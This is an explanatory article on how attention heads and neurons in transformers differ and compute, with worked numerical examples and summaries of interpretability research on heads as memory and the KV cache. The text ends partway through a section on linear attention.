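# Attention heads and neurons in transformers: how they differ and what heads do

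## What a transformer is made of, and the question about heads

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Transformers have two kinds of working parts, attention heads and neurons. The heads distinguish them from most other neural networks, which consist almost entirely of neurons, the older kind of part.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The leading systems then were mostly recurrent networks, which go through a text one word at a time and update a running summary at each word. For the first word of a hundred-word passage to influence the last, information about it had to survive about a hundred updates. In a transformer, a head can link the two words in a single step, however far apart they are.

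### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a program cuts the text into tokens. Each token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones break into pieces, sometimes oddly. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which can be one token when a space comes before it and two, "R" and "alph", when none does.

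The model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To produce a passage, software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

*Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI*, an April 2022 article in Quanta Magazine, uses the example "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A person expects "Smith" next. If each word is one token, the text has eight tokens at eight positions, where a position is a token's place in the text.

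The model keeps a separate vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each position. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, each vector has 768 entries. It starts as the sum of a vector the model has learned for the token, which is the same wherever the token occurs, and a vector that marks the position. So the vectors for the two occurrences of "Doctor", at positions 1 and 8, initially differ only in the position vector added to each. (Many newer models introduce position inside the heads instead.)

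From there the vector changes only by addition. Each head and each neuron computes a vector of the same length, and the model adds it to what is already there. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. In their account, the stream is a channel that does no processing of its own. Every part receives what earlier parts have added, and each addition stays until a later part cancels it by adding its negative. They saw hints that a few heads and neurons do this, perhaps to free up room. People often say that heads and neurons "read from" and "write to" the stream, meaning that a part takes the vector as its input and the model adds the part's output to it.

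After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. The vector at position 8 gives the prediction for the token at position 9.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no heads and no neurons. The token's starting vector would go straight to the output, so the prediction could depend only on the present token. At best, the model could learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". It might learn that surnames follow "Doctor", but it would have no way to favour "Smith" over any other surname, because nothing at position 8 would depend on the token at position 2.

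### What a layer does

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by a set of neurons. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. The neuron half of the layer is called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Vaswani and colleagues called it a feed-forward network.

A head takes a weighted mix of information from several positions and adds it to one position. In GPT-2 and most language models since, the head can draw only on that position and earlier ones. This restriction matters in training because the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. If position 3 could draw on position 4, the model could copy the answer.

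A neuron works on one position at a time. It computes a single number from the vector at that position, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the position's vector. The same 3,072 neurons run separately at each of the example's eight positions.

The heads of a layer run side by side, and none of them receives what the others in that layer produce. The neurons come afterwards, so their input already includes the heads' contributions. Vaswani and colleagues had described the heads of a layer as a block, whose outputs the model joins end to end and multiplies by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is mathematically the same as letting each head add its own output to the stream, which makes it legitimate to ask what a particular head contributed. If one leaves aside some constants and the steps that rescale the vector before each part reads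 it, the finished vector at any position of GPT-2 small is a plain sum:

finished vector = token vector + position vector + 144 head outputs + 36,864 neuron outputs

That is 37,010 vectors in all. The later ones depend on the earlier ones, so the sum does not split the model's computation into independent pieces, but it does show that the model contains little besides heads and neurons.

Researchers agree that in this layout neurons never combine positions, so "Smith" at position 2 can affect the prediction at position 8 only through a head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position, and attention layers as moving and processing information between positions. Once a head has brought information about "Smith" to position 8, the neurons there can process it too.

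### What training fixes and what the text changes

A transformer's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers by which its parts multiply their inputs. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions on a large body of text, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it runs, so they vary with the text. They include the vectors in the residual stream, the single number each neuron produces, and the output of each head.

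Attention weights are activations, despite their name. They are the shares, adding up to one, that a head gives to the positions it draws on, and the head computes them again for each text. Training fixes only the rule for computing them.

A transformer's designer decides how many heads and neurons it has and what kind of arithmetic they can do, but training determines what each one does. The result can vary from one training run to the next. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared models of the same architecture, trained on the same data from five different random starting points. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in each. By their threshold, only about 4% of the neurons in a GPT-2 small model had such counterparts in the other four, and about 1% did in the next larger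 size. The threshold is a choice, as they acknowledge, and the comparison doesn't cover heads, but the result is still a good reason not to expect the architecture alone to reveal what any given part does.

### How many heads and neurons there are

GPT-2 small is a useful reference point because its dimensions are public and researchers know it well. Gurnee and colleagues report that it has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Researchers still use the same design; *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses it for models trained from scratch.

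GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. It has roughly 124 million parameters, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), while the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion.

| | GPT-2 small (2019) | A.X K2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 61 |
| Heads per layer | 12 | 64 |
| Heads in all | 144 | 3,904 |
| Neurons at work per layer, at one position | 3,072 | 18,432 |
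| Numbers in each position's vector | 768 | 7,168 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50,257 | 163,840 |

Most layers of A.X K2 have about half a million neurons, far more than the 18,432 listed in the table. These neurons are divided into groups called experts. For each token, a small component called the router selects a few experts and leaves the rest idle.

This mixture-of-experts arrangement is one of several changes since 2019. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) describes the others in the leading open models. Heads now often share some of their components to save memory, some heads can draw only on a window of recent tokens, and the formula for a neuron has changed slightly. Raschka's overall impression is that the structure has remained very similar, so what a reader learns about the layout of heads and neurons from GPT-2 small carries over to newer models.

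GPT-2 is a less safe guide to what the parts of larger models do. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons that matter most for each of 46 tasks. In six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, they found largely separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. GPT-2 showed only the broad split between language and everything else, but it did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, so it is a poor model in which to look for the neurons that perform them.

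A head is also much larger than a neuron. With these dimensions, GPT-2 small has about 39 million parameters in its token vectors, 28 million in its heads and 57 million in its neurons. The neurons have twice as many parameters as the heads in total, but there are 256 times as many neurons, so a single head has about 197,000 parameters and a single neuron about 1,500. A head therefore has far more capacity than a neuron to do something complicated, or to do several things.

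### What it could mean that heads "remember"

Researchers have wondered what heads are for since the transformer was introduced. Vaswani and colleagues looked at where the heads of their translation model attended and remarked that individual heads clearly learn different tasks, many of them apparently related to grammar and meaning, but they did not investigate much further.

Five years later, according to Quanta Magazine, people generally understood heads as allowing a program to remember multiple words of input, but that interpretation was "far from certain". Two studies from the AI company Anthropic, one of them by Elhage and colleagues, prompted the article. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University, who commented on the work, said that attention clearly works but that the question is what it is doing, and guessed that it is doing "a whole lot of stuff that we don't know".

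Researchers have learned a good deal since, and the guess has held up well. As late as July 2025, Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that their earlier diagrams of a model's computation had left out why heads attend to one position rather than another, and that for many prompts this was the crux. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for inspecting heads, which they say are harder to visualise than neurons. They took four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as case studies and ended without a full description of two of them.

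Part of the problem with the standard answer is that "remember" could mean at least three things, which are easy to tell apart in the example.

The model might store the earlier text. It can use "Smith" to compute the prediction at position 8 only if some information about "Smith" is still somewhere in the machine.

It might find the relevant part of that text. Position 2 is the useful one of the eight, and something has to distinguish it from the positions of "store" and "because".

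A head might instead move the information it finds to the position where that information is used. The prediction comes from the vector at position 8, so information about "Smith" has to get into that vector.

Recalling a word from the prompt involves three jobs: keeping a record of the words, picking out the right one, and passing on which word it is. A model could do any one of these badly and the others well. It could keep a perfect record of every word but be unable to pick out the right one. Or it could pick out "Smith" but pass on only that the word is a name, and so predict a surname that may not be "Smith". The claim that heads let a model remember doesn't specify which of these jobs the heads do. People also use "memory" for what a model learned in training, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", which is stored in the parameters whatever the prompt.

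On one view, heads let a model remember earlier words. Elhage and colleagues instead describe a head's basic action as moving information from one position to another. A third view is that heads also do calculations of their own. For example, one head that Luger and colleagues examined helps calculate the width of the current line of text. Researchers disagree about whether heads deal with the text at hand while neurons hold the facts learned in training. They have also long argued over whether a head's attention weights show what the head does. It is also unclear whether each head has one job, or whether some heads do several unrelated things and some jobs are spread over many heads.

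## How a head and a neuron each compute

Training determines what each head does, but all heads do the same kind of arithmetic, which limits what any of them could do. The same is true of neurons. The formulas below use the dimensions of GPT-2 small, where the vector at each position has 768 entries. They omit the rescaling that the model applies to a vector before each part uses it, and most of the constants that the model adds.

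As an example, we can shorten the "Doctor Smith" text to the three tokens "Doctor", "Smith", "Doctor". We assume that each position's vector has only two entries, one for "Doctor" and one for "Smith", and we ignore the position vectors. The three positions then start with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

### An attention head, step by step

A head has four matrices of learned weights: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives a new vector whose entries are weighted sums of the old entries. W_Q, W_K and W_V each turn a 768-entry vector into a 64-entry one. W_O turns a 64-entry vector into a 768-entry one.

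Write x_i for the vector at position i, where the model will add the head's output, and x_j for the vector at a position the head may draw on. The head first computes three short vectors:

- the query, q_i = W_Q x_i
- the key, k_j = W_K x_j
- the value, v_j = W_V x_j

Researchers usually describe the query as what position i looks for, the key as what the query is matched against at position j, and the value as the information position j passes on.

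The head then scores position j by taking the dot product of the query and the key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is large when the vectors point in similar directions.

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √64

Dividing by √64, which is 8, keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of the query and the key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product over 64 entries has variance 64, so values around 8 or −8 would be common. With scores that far apart, nearly all the weight goes to one position. They suspected that this slows training, because small changes to the head's parameters then have almost no effect on the weights.

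The model then masks every position after i by setting its score to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of exactly zero in the next step.

That step is the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) ÷ (the sum of e^score over positions 1 to i)

The weights are all positive and add up to one. In the example, suppose the scores at the last token are 0 for the first "Doctor", 2 for "Smith" and 0 for the last "Doctor" itself. Since e⁰ is 1 and e² is about 7.39, the total is about 9.39, and the weights are about 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107.

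Finally, the head takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by the output matrix:

output(i) = W_O × (weight(i, 1) v_1 + weight(i, 2) v_2 + … + weight(i, i) v_i)

Suppose the values in the example are the starting vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and that W_O leaves them unchanged. The head's output at the last token is then (0.213, 0.787), which is mostly "Smith" with some "Doctor". The model adds this to the vector already there, (1, 0), and gets (1.213, 0.787).

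### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these steps amount to two computations that share no parameters. To see this, put the definitions of the query and the key into the formula for the score:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / 8, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

(The ᵀ turns a vector or a matrix on its side so that the whole product is one number.) In place of the query and the key, the product now has a single matrix, W_QK, that compares the vectors at two positions. In the example, this matrix needs only one non-zero entry to give the scores 0, 2, 0. That entry pairs "Doctor" at the position doing the reading with "Smith" at the position being read.

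The value disappears in the same way. Multiplying a sum by W_O gives the same result as multiplying each term by W_O and then adding, so

output(i) = the sum over j of weight(i, j) × W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK belongs to the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads from. W_OV belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head reads there and what it writes. A head could have a QK circuit that picks out surnames and an OV circuit that passes on only the fact that the token is a name. This is how the head in the first section can find "Smith" without giving the model the information it needs to predict that surname.

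On this account, queries, keys and values are only intermediate results. McCormick (2025) goes further and explains attention with the query and key matrices merged from the start. This is a way to think about a head, but running one this way would be inefficient because the merged matrix is much larger. In GPT-2 small, W_QK written out in full has 589,824 entries, while W_Q and W_K together have 98,304.

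Elhage and colleagues defend the split with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model once, recording every attention weight, and then running it again on the same text with the weights held at those values. In the second run, each head is linear because it only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds them in fixed proportions. In a model made only of heads, the scores for the next token would then be a linear function of the tokens. So a head reads and writes linearly, and only its choice of where to read is nonlinear.

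The split also limits what a head can do, because the OV circuit has no access to the position that will receive its output. If two positions give "keep" the same weight, the head adds the same contribution from "keep" to both. Elhage and colleagues often saw the resulting errors in models with a single layer of heads. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They thought the heads that caused these errors probably still helped the model on balance.

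Position information can also reach the two circuits differently. GPT-2 adds the position vector to the stream, so both circuits can use it. Elhage and colleagues used models that add position information only when computing queries and keys, and the rotary method common in newer models likewise keeps it out of the stream. In both cases, a token's position affects how much weight a head gives it but is not directly recorded in the value the head takes from it.

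### Why the heads of a layer add up

GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, each producing a 64-entry weighted sum of values. Call these sums r¹ to r¹². The model joins them end to end and multiplies by one 768 × 768 matrix, yet the heads still add up independently. The first 64 columns of that matrix only ever multiply entries of r¹, the next 64 only entries of r², and so on. Cutting the matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns therefore changes nothing:

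W_O [r¹, r², …, r¹²] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O¹² r¹²

Each block is one head's output matrix. Deleting a head removes its term from the sum and leaves the other eleven terms unchanged. The later layers' outputs do change, because those layers take the sum as input.

Twelve small heads have an advantage over one large one because a head has only one set of attention weights at each position. If a prediction depends on both a surname and the tense of an earlier verb, a single head would have to split its weight between the two tokens and write a blend of their values. Vaswani and colleagues described this averaging as a loss of resolution and proposed using several heads to counteract it. Their model had 8 heads of 64 entries each, which took about the same amount of computation as one head with all 512.

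### A neuron, step by step

A neuron has an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out, each with 768 entries, and a constant b known as the bias. At position i it computes one number, its activation, and the model adds that multiple of w_out to the stream:

activation = f(w_in · x_i + b)

output = activation × w_out

Here f is a nonlinear function that takes one number and returns one number. The original transformer used ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

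Without f, a layer of 3,072 neurons would reduce to one 768 × 768 matrix, because two matrices applied one after the other are equivalent to a single matrix. With f, a neuron can stay at zero until its input passes a threshold, so it can respond to two things together but to neither alone.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has input vector (0.5, 1) and bias −1. At the last position of the example, the head has already run, so the vector there is (1.213, 0.787). The neuron's input is 0.5 × 1.213 + 1 × 0.787 − 1, or about 0.39, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Before the bias, 0.5 of the total comes from the last token itself and about 0.89 comes from what the head added.

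If a neutral word with a score of 0 and a value of (0, 0) replaces "Smith", all three scores are equal, so each position gets a third of the weight. The head writes (0.667, 0) and the vector becomes (1.667, 0). The neuron's input is then about −0.17, and its output is 0.

"Smith" alone does not activate the neuron either. If neutral words replace both "Doctor" tokens and the attention weights stay the same, the vector at the last position is (0, 0.787), the neuron's input is about −0.21, and its output is again 0.

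So this neuron responds to "Doctor" at the last position together with "Smith" earlier. It can do so only because the head brings information about "Smith" to the last position. Without the head, the neuron's input would come from the last token's own vector alone and would be only −0.5.

Elhage and colleagues give the general formula for a neuron's input in a one-layer model as a direct term from the token at its position plus one term for each head. In effect, the neuron has one set of weights for the present token and a separate set for the tokens each head attends to. They compare this to image-recognition networks, where a neuron has a separate set of weights for each neighbouring patch. The heads correspond to the neighbouring patches, except that the text determines which positions count as neighbours.

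Current models mostly use a gated neuron. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, notes that modern transformers have replaced ReLU with SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors:

activation = SiLU(w_gate · x_i) × (w_in · x_i)

SiLU, another smoothed ReLU, multiplies a number z by 1 / (1 + e^−z), a fraction close to 1 when z is large and close to 0 when z is very negative. So when the gate's dot product is strongly negative, the activation is close to zero almost regardless of the other dot product. A gated neuron has three vectors instead of two, but it still works on one position and adds a multiple of one fixed vector. Papers often leave the gate out of their formulas. For example, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) omits it for three Llama 3 models, whose neurons are gated.

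### Where the two differ

| In GPT-2 small | Attention head | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Positions it draws on | The present one and all earlier ones | The present one |
| How it gets a score | Compares the vectors at two positions | Compares one position's vector with a fixed vector |
| What happens to the score | Softmax across all the positions | GELU on that one number |
| What the result multiplies | Values computed from the text | A vector fixed in training |
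| Independent directions in its output | Up to 64 | 1 |
| Learned weights, without biases | 196,608 | 1,536 |

A neuron's activation changes from text to text, but the weights that mix its inputs and the vector it writes stay the same, so it can only write more or less of that one vector. A head recomputes both its mixing weights, which are the attention weights, and the vectors it mixes. It can therefore write something about a name that never occurred in training, provided the name's tokens have left some trace in the stream.

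A head also does more work at later positions. It compares its query with eight keys at position 8 and with 1,000 keys at position 1,000. A neuron does the same two operations at both positions.

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so more weight on one position means less on the others. We can extend the example to "Doctor Smith Jones Doctor", where "Jones" also scores 2 and its value points in a third direction, which the neuron ignores. The weight on "Smith" falls from 0.787 to 0.440, though its score is still 2. The vector at the last position now has 1.119 for "Doctor" and 0.440 for "Smith", which brings the neuron's input to exactly 0, so adding one surname has switched the neuron off.

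A neuron's activation depends only on the vector at its position, not on the other neurons in its layer, so any number of them can be active together. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) counted the active neurons in an older 16-layer model with 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer.

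Competition also means that only differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score in the example leaves the weights at 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107, whereas adding 5 to a ReLU neuron's input changes its output from 0.39 to 5.39. A head therefore can't directly signal that nothing in the text matches well. Its weights must still add up to one, so its output is small only when the weight goes to positions whose values contribute little. When the neutral word replaced "Smith", the head still wrote (0.667, 0).

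Luger and colleagues suggest that competition could let a head prioritize one type of token over another. If tokens of type A always score well above tokens of type B, the head attends to A when A is present and to B otherwise. They do not know how often real heads work this way, because their methods have so far examined one pair of positions at a time, which does not reveal a rule that depends on competing positions.

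### Size, rank and doing several jobs

A head has four matrices of 768 × 64 entries and a neuron has two vectors of 768, so one head has as many weights as 128 neurons. In the usual design, the vector has d entries and an MLP layer has 4d neurons. According to Geva and colleagues, the heads of a layer then have 4d² weights and the neurons have 8d², or two thirds of the total.

What a part can express depends more on its rank than on its size. The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions it can carry. A neuron's output always lies along w_out, so its rank is one. A head's W_OV matrix maps 768 entries to 768 entries, but everything passes through a 64-entry value, so its rank is at most 64 and the head cannot pass on all of a position's vector. Elhage and colleagues remark that a model can, and sometimes does, work around this limit by giving a second head the same attention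 pattern.

The comparison that produces a head's score also has rank up to 64. The score can therefore add up many separate terms, such as one that links surnames to the titles before them and another that links closing brackets to opening ones. A neuron without a gate has one input vector, so anything that activates it must do so through a single weighted sum.

Researchers have more reason to examine a single neuron's activation than a single entry of a head's query. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some reason to line features up with single neurons. A feature here is a direction in the model's vectors that stands for a recognisable property of the text. Rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, so there is no reason for any one of a query's 64 entries to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues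 say that neuron activations have a privileged basis and that queries, keys and values do not. A privileged basis only encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues had expected neurons to be readable for this reason, but in practice they found them much harder to understand than heads.

Rank also affects how a head or neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated things. Superposition means storing more features than there are units or dimensions, so that each feature is spread over several of them. Luger and colleagues argue that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition.

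A neuron may be active both for French text and for dates. In either case the model adds a multiple of the same vector to the stream, so later parts of the model cannot use that vector to distinguish the two. To do so, they need other neurons that are active for only one of the two. The information then lies in the pattern across several neurons, which is called superposition.

A gated neuron has the same limit, even though its activation can be negative. If French made the activation positive and dates made it negative, the two would cancel in a French text full of dates. Two features sharing one dimension would also already be superposition.

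A head can write in one direction when it handles French and in another when it handles dates, and a later component can read either direction without help from any other head. So finding that a head does two unrelated things does not show that it shares either of them with other heads, whereas the same finding for a neuron does imply sharing with other neurons. Whether polysemantic heads exist is a separate question that requires evidence from trained models.

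High rank makes heads harder to break into simple parts. For an MLP layer, researchers can train a replacement called a transcoder, made of units built like neurons, with the aim that each unit represents one feature. Each unit has rank one and is simple to describe. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of rank-one heads cannot closely approximate every real head. They write that most of what heads do may need only a rank of two to six, which would be manageable. Some of it might need nearly the full rank, and researchers have little experience describing computations of such high rank.

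### How deep does the difference go?

Despite these differences, the two formulas have the same form. Each computes scores, applies a nonlinear function to them, and uses the results to weight a sum of vectors. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, write both as φ(S)U, where S is the scores, φ the nonlinear function and U the vectors being summed. For a head, φ is softmax and U contains the values. For an MLP layer, φ is ReLU or GELU and U contains the neurons' output vectors.

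The idea is as old as the transformer. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's inventors had themselves pointed out that one could read an MLP layer as a kind of attention. Geva and colleagues made the reading popular. They write the layer, without its bias terms, as

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a neuron's input vector, which they call a key, and each row of V is its output vector, which they call a value. They set this beside the formula for a neural memory, an earlier device that stores pairs of keys and values:

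memory(x) = softmax(x · Kᵀ) · V

The only formal difference is that the memory uses softmax, so its entries compete for weight, while the neurons' activations need not sum to a fixed value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this reading, starting from the same sum with the biases restored.

A head and an MLP layer can both be viewed as lookup tables, but their entries come from different sources. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 entries, which are fixed in training and are the same for every text. A head at position 8 has eight entries, one for each position so far, and computes them from the text itself. Geva and colleagues went on to study what the MLP's entries contain, which bears on whether neurons hold learned facts.

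Chen and colleagues use the common template to trace a prediction back through heads and MLP layers and find which words of the prompt were responsible for it. They tested the method on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Alice". On 97% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, it identified the correct name as most responsible. The method still needs separate rules for heads and MLP layers. It measures an earlier part's influence on a head by the spread of that part's contributions to the scores, because adding the same constant to all of them has no effect. For an MLP layer, a constant does matter, so the method uses the overall size of the contribution. The trace can also move to another position when it passes through a head, but not when it passes through an MLP layer.

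In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019), Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues had already tested how much the missing softmax matters. They removed the MLP layers from a transformer and gave each head extra keys and values that were learned in training and did not depend on the text. These persistent vectors compete with the words of the text in the same softmax.

The network did well by the standards of 2019. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it reached a perplexity of 20.6, compared with 24.0 for the best earlier model of similar size. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A version with 114 million parameters matched a transformer with 209 million at predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time.

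In their other experiments, replacing ReLU with softmax inside ordinary MLP layers did not work as well as the full redesign, so the nonlinear function can't be swapped freely. Removing the persistent vectors, which leaves a transformer without neurons, made the network much worse, though the comparison is not quite fair because it also cut the network to 38 million parameters. Still, the experiments indicate that a transformer can do without a separate MLP layer if it has another store of learned vectors that do not come from the text, as this design has in its heads. Developers have not generally adopted the design, and the leading open models in Raschka's 2025 comparison keep their MLP layers.

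Sukhbaatar and colleagues had to change the network and retrain it. But Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that heads can exactly reproduce an existing MLP layer if its neurons use SiLU and have no gate. Each neuron becomes one head whose queries, keys and values have a single entry instead of 64.

The construction adds an extra position with a fixed vector, the bias token. A special mask lets each position attend only to itself and the bias token. If a neuron's input is z, the new head gives its own position a score of 0 and the bias token a score of −z. Softmax over these two scores gives its own position a weight of 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same fraction that appears in SiLU. The value at its own position is z times the neuron's output vector, and the bias token's value is zero. So the head writes SiLU(z) times the output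 vector, just as the neuron would.

For the neuron in the example, z is 0.39. The head's weight on its own position is 0.597, and it writes 0.235 times the output vector, while the ReLU neuron writes 0.39 times it. Making the softmax sharper brings the two outputs closer. If the construction multiplies the input by ten and divides the result by ten, the head writes 0.386 times the vector. The head can match ReLU as closely as desired, but never exactly. A rescaled SiLU stays within about 0.02 of GELU.

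The conversion would add 49,152 heads to each layer of GPT-3, which has only 96. Huben and Morris point out that GPT-3's MLP layers are twice the size of its attention layers when measured in parameters, but about 500 times the size when measured in heads, which may help explain why researchers find MLP layers so hard to interpret. They hoped that methods that work on heads would carry over to neurons, and named scale as the main obstacle. Nobody had shown that a model trained in this form from the start could compete with an ordinary one.

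The special mask is a weak point because ordinary heads can draw on all earlier positions. Huben and Morris show that one can build the mask into the head's own weights instead. This requires adding to the vectors a marker for every position, and using a constant large enough to outweigh all other scores, about 1.6 billion by their estimate for GPT-2. They expect a model with such large numbers to train badly.

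The proof does not extend directly to the gated neurons of current models. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies SiLU of one dot product by a second dot product. SiLU multiplies its input by a fraction, so the neuron's output is a fraction times two dot products. In the construction, softmax supplies the fraction, and the value supplies only one dot product because it is a linear function of the vector. A single head of this kind therefore cannot include the other dot product.

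Where the equivalence is exact, heads can reproduce neurons, but neurons still cannot reproduce an ordinary head because they never combine information from different positions. The construction that turns a head into a neuron switches off everything in the table above that sets a head apart, so the resulting head never attends to another word, writes in only one direction, and has no competition between words.

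## The view that heads let a model remember earlier words

The idea that attention is a kind of memory is older than the transformer. It comes from machine translation, where researchers introduced attention because their networks lost information from long sentences.

### The origin in translation

The neural translation systems of 2014 combined two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence word by word and produced one vector, and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector. The vector was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this fixed size was a bottleneck. Their encoder instead kept a vector for every word of the sentence. Before writing each new word, the decoder scored all of these vectors against its own current state,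 turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and took the weighted sum of the vectors.

This is nearly what a head does today. The main difference is that the earlier mechanism used a single vector for both matching and content, whereas a head computes a separate key and value. The earlier mechanism also computed the scores with a small neural network, while a head uses a dot product.

On English-to-French translation, the new network scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The old design scored 17.82 after training on the same sentences. Its scores fell steeply as sentences got longer, while the new network's scores held steady even at 50 words or more. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The old network translated the beginning well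 but then made the right depend on the doctor's state of health. The new encoder also read sentences in both directions, so attention may not explain all of the improvement, but a bottleneck would cause this kind of failure on long sentences.

Other researchers were building networks with an explicit memory at about the same time. A neural Turing machine is a network connected to a table of vectors. To read from the table, the network produces a vector, compares it with every row, and receives an average of the rows, weighted toward the best matches. Memory networks used a similar step to answer questions about a stored text. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) cites both designs for the view that attention is a store of keys and values. However, a neural Turing machine can also erase and overwrite its rows, while a transformer only adds entries as the text gets longer.

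### Keys as addresses, values as contents

In the modern form of this view, every earlier position has an entry in memory. The key is the entry's address, the value is its content, and the query is a request. Attention compares the query with every key and returns a mix of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. Ordinary computer memory uses exact numerical addresses, so a request with one wrong digit returns the wrong item. In "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", the query at the last token would match the key at "Smith", and the value there would supply the surname.

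In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether keys and values have these roles in seven models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. They paired prompts that had the same length and a similar structure but different correct answers. When they ran a model on one prompt using the values it had computed for the other, it gave the other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. When they swapped just the keys, the models did not switch to the other answer, but they gave the right one only about 30% to 40% of the time. Dinh and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, because the content is still there but the model fails to retrieve it.

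That result fits the address-and-content reading well, but it does not establish that values are copies of words, because the answers were facts the models had learned in training and did not appear in the prompts. The swap also affected all the heads together, so it provides little evidence about any one of them.

### A store that grows with the text

At each step of generating text, a transformer uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change as new tokens are added, because each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. Software therefore computes them once and stores them in the KV cache.

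In GPT-2 small, each head has a key and a value of 64 entries per token. The 12 heads of a layer together store 2 × 768 numbers, and the 12 layers store

2 × 768 × 12 = 18,432 numbers per token.

For 1,024 tokens, the longest text GPT-2 accepts, this comes to about 18.9 million numbers, or 15% of the model's parameter count.

A cache greatly reduces the work of generating text because the model processes each position only once. To generate 1,000 tokens without a cache, it would have to process one position, then two, and so on up to 1,000, for a total of 500,500. But the cache takes up memory, and it grows by the same amount with every token. Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, note that for long texts it often takes up more memory than the model's parameters. To reduce this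 memory use, many newer models let groups of heads share keys and values.

### What happens when the memory has a fixed size

If heads give a model access to earlier words, a model without that access should be worse at recalling them. Recurrent models are a way to test this, because they compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state.

Linear attention is the closest relative of ordinary attention among them. In its simplest form, a head drops the softmax and keeps a single matrix M. For each token it adds the product of the value and the key, and to read from the matrix it multiplies by the query:

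M_new = M_old + v kᵀ

output = M q = the sum over j of (k_j · q) v_j

If each key and each value has 64 entries, M has 4,096 numbers, however long the text is. An ordinary head's share of the cache reaches that size after 32 tokens.

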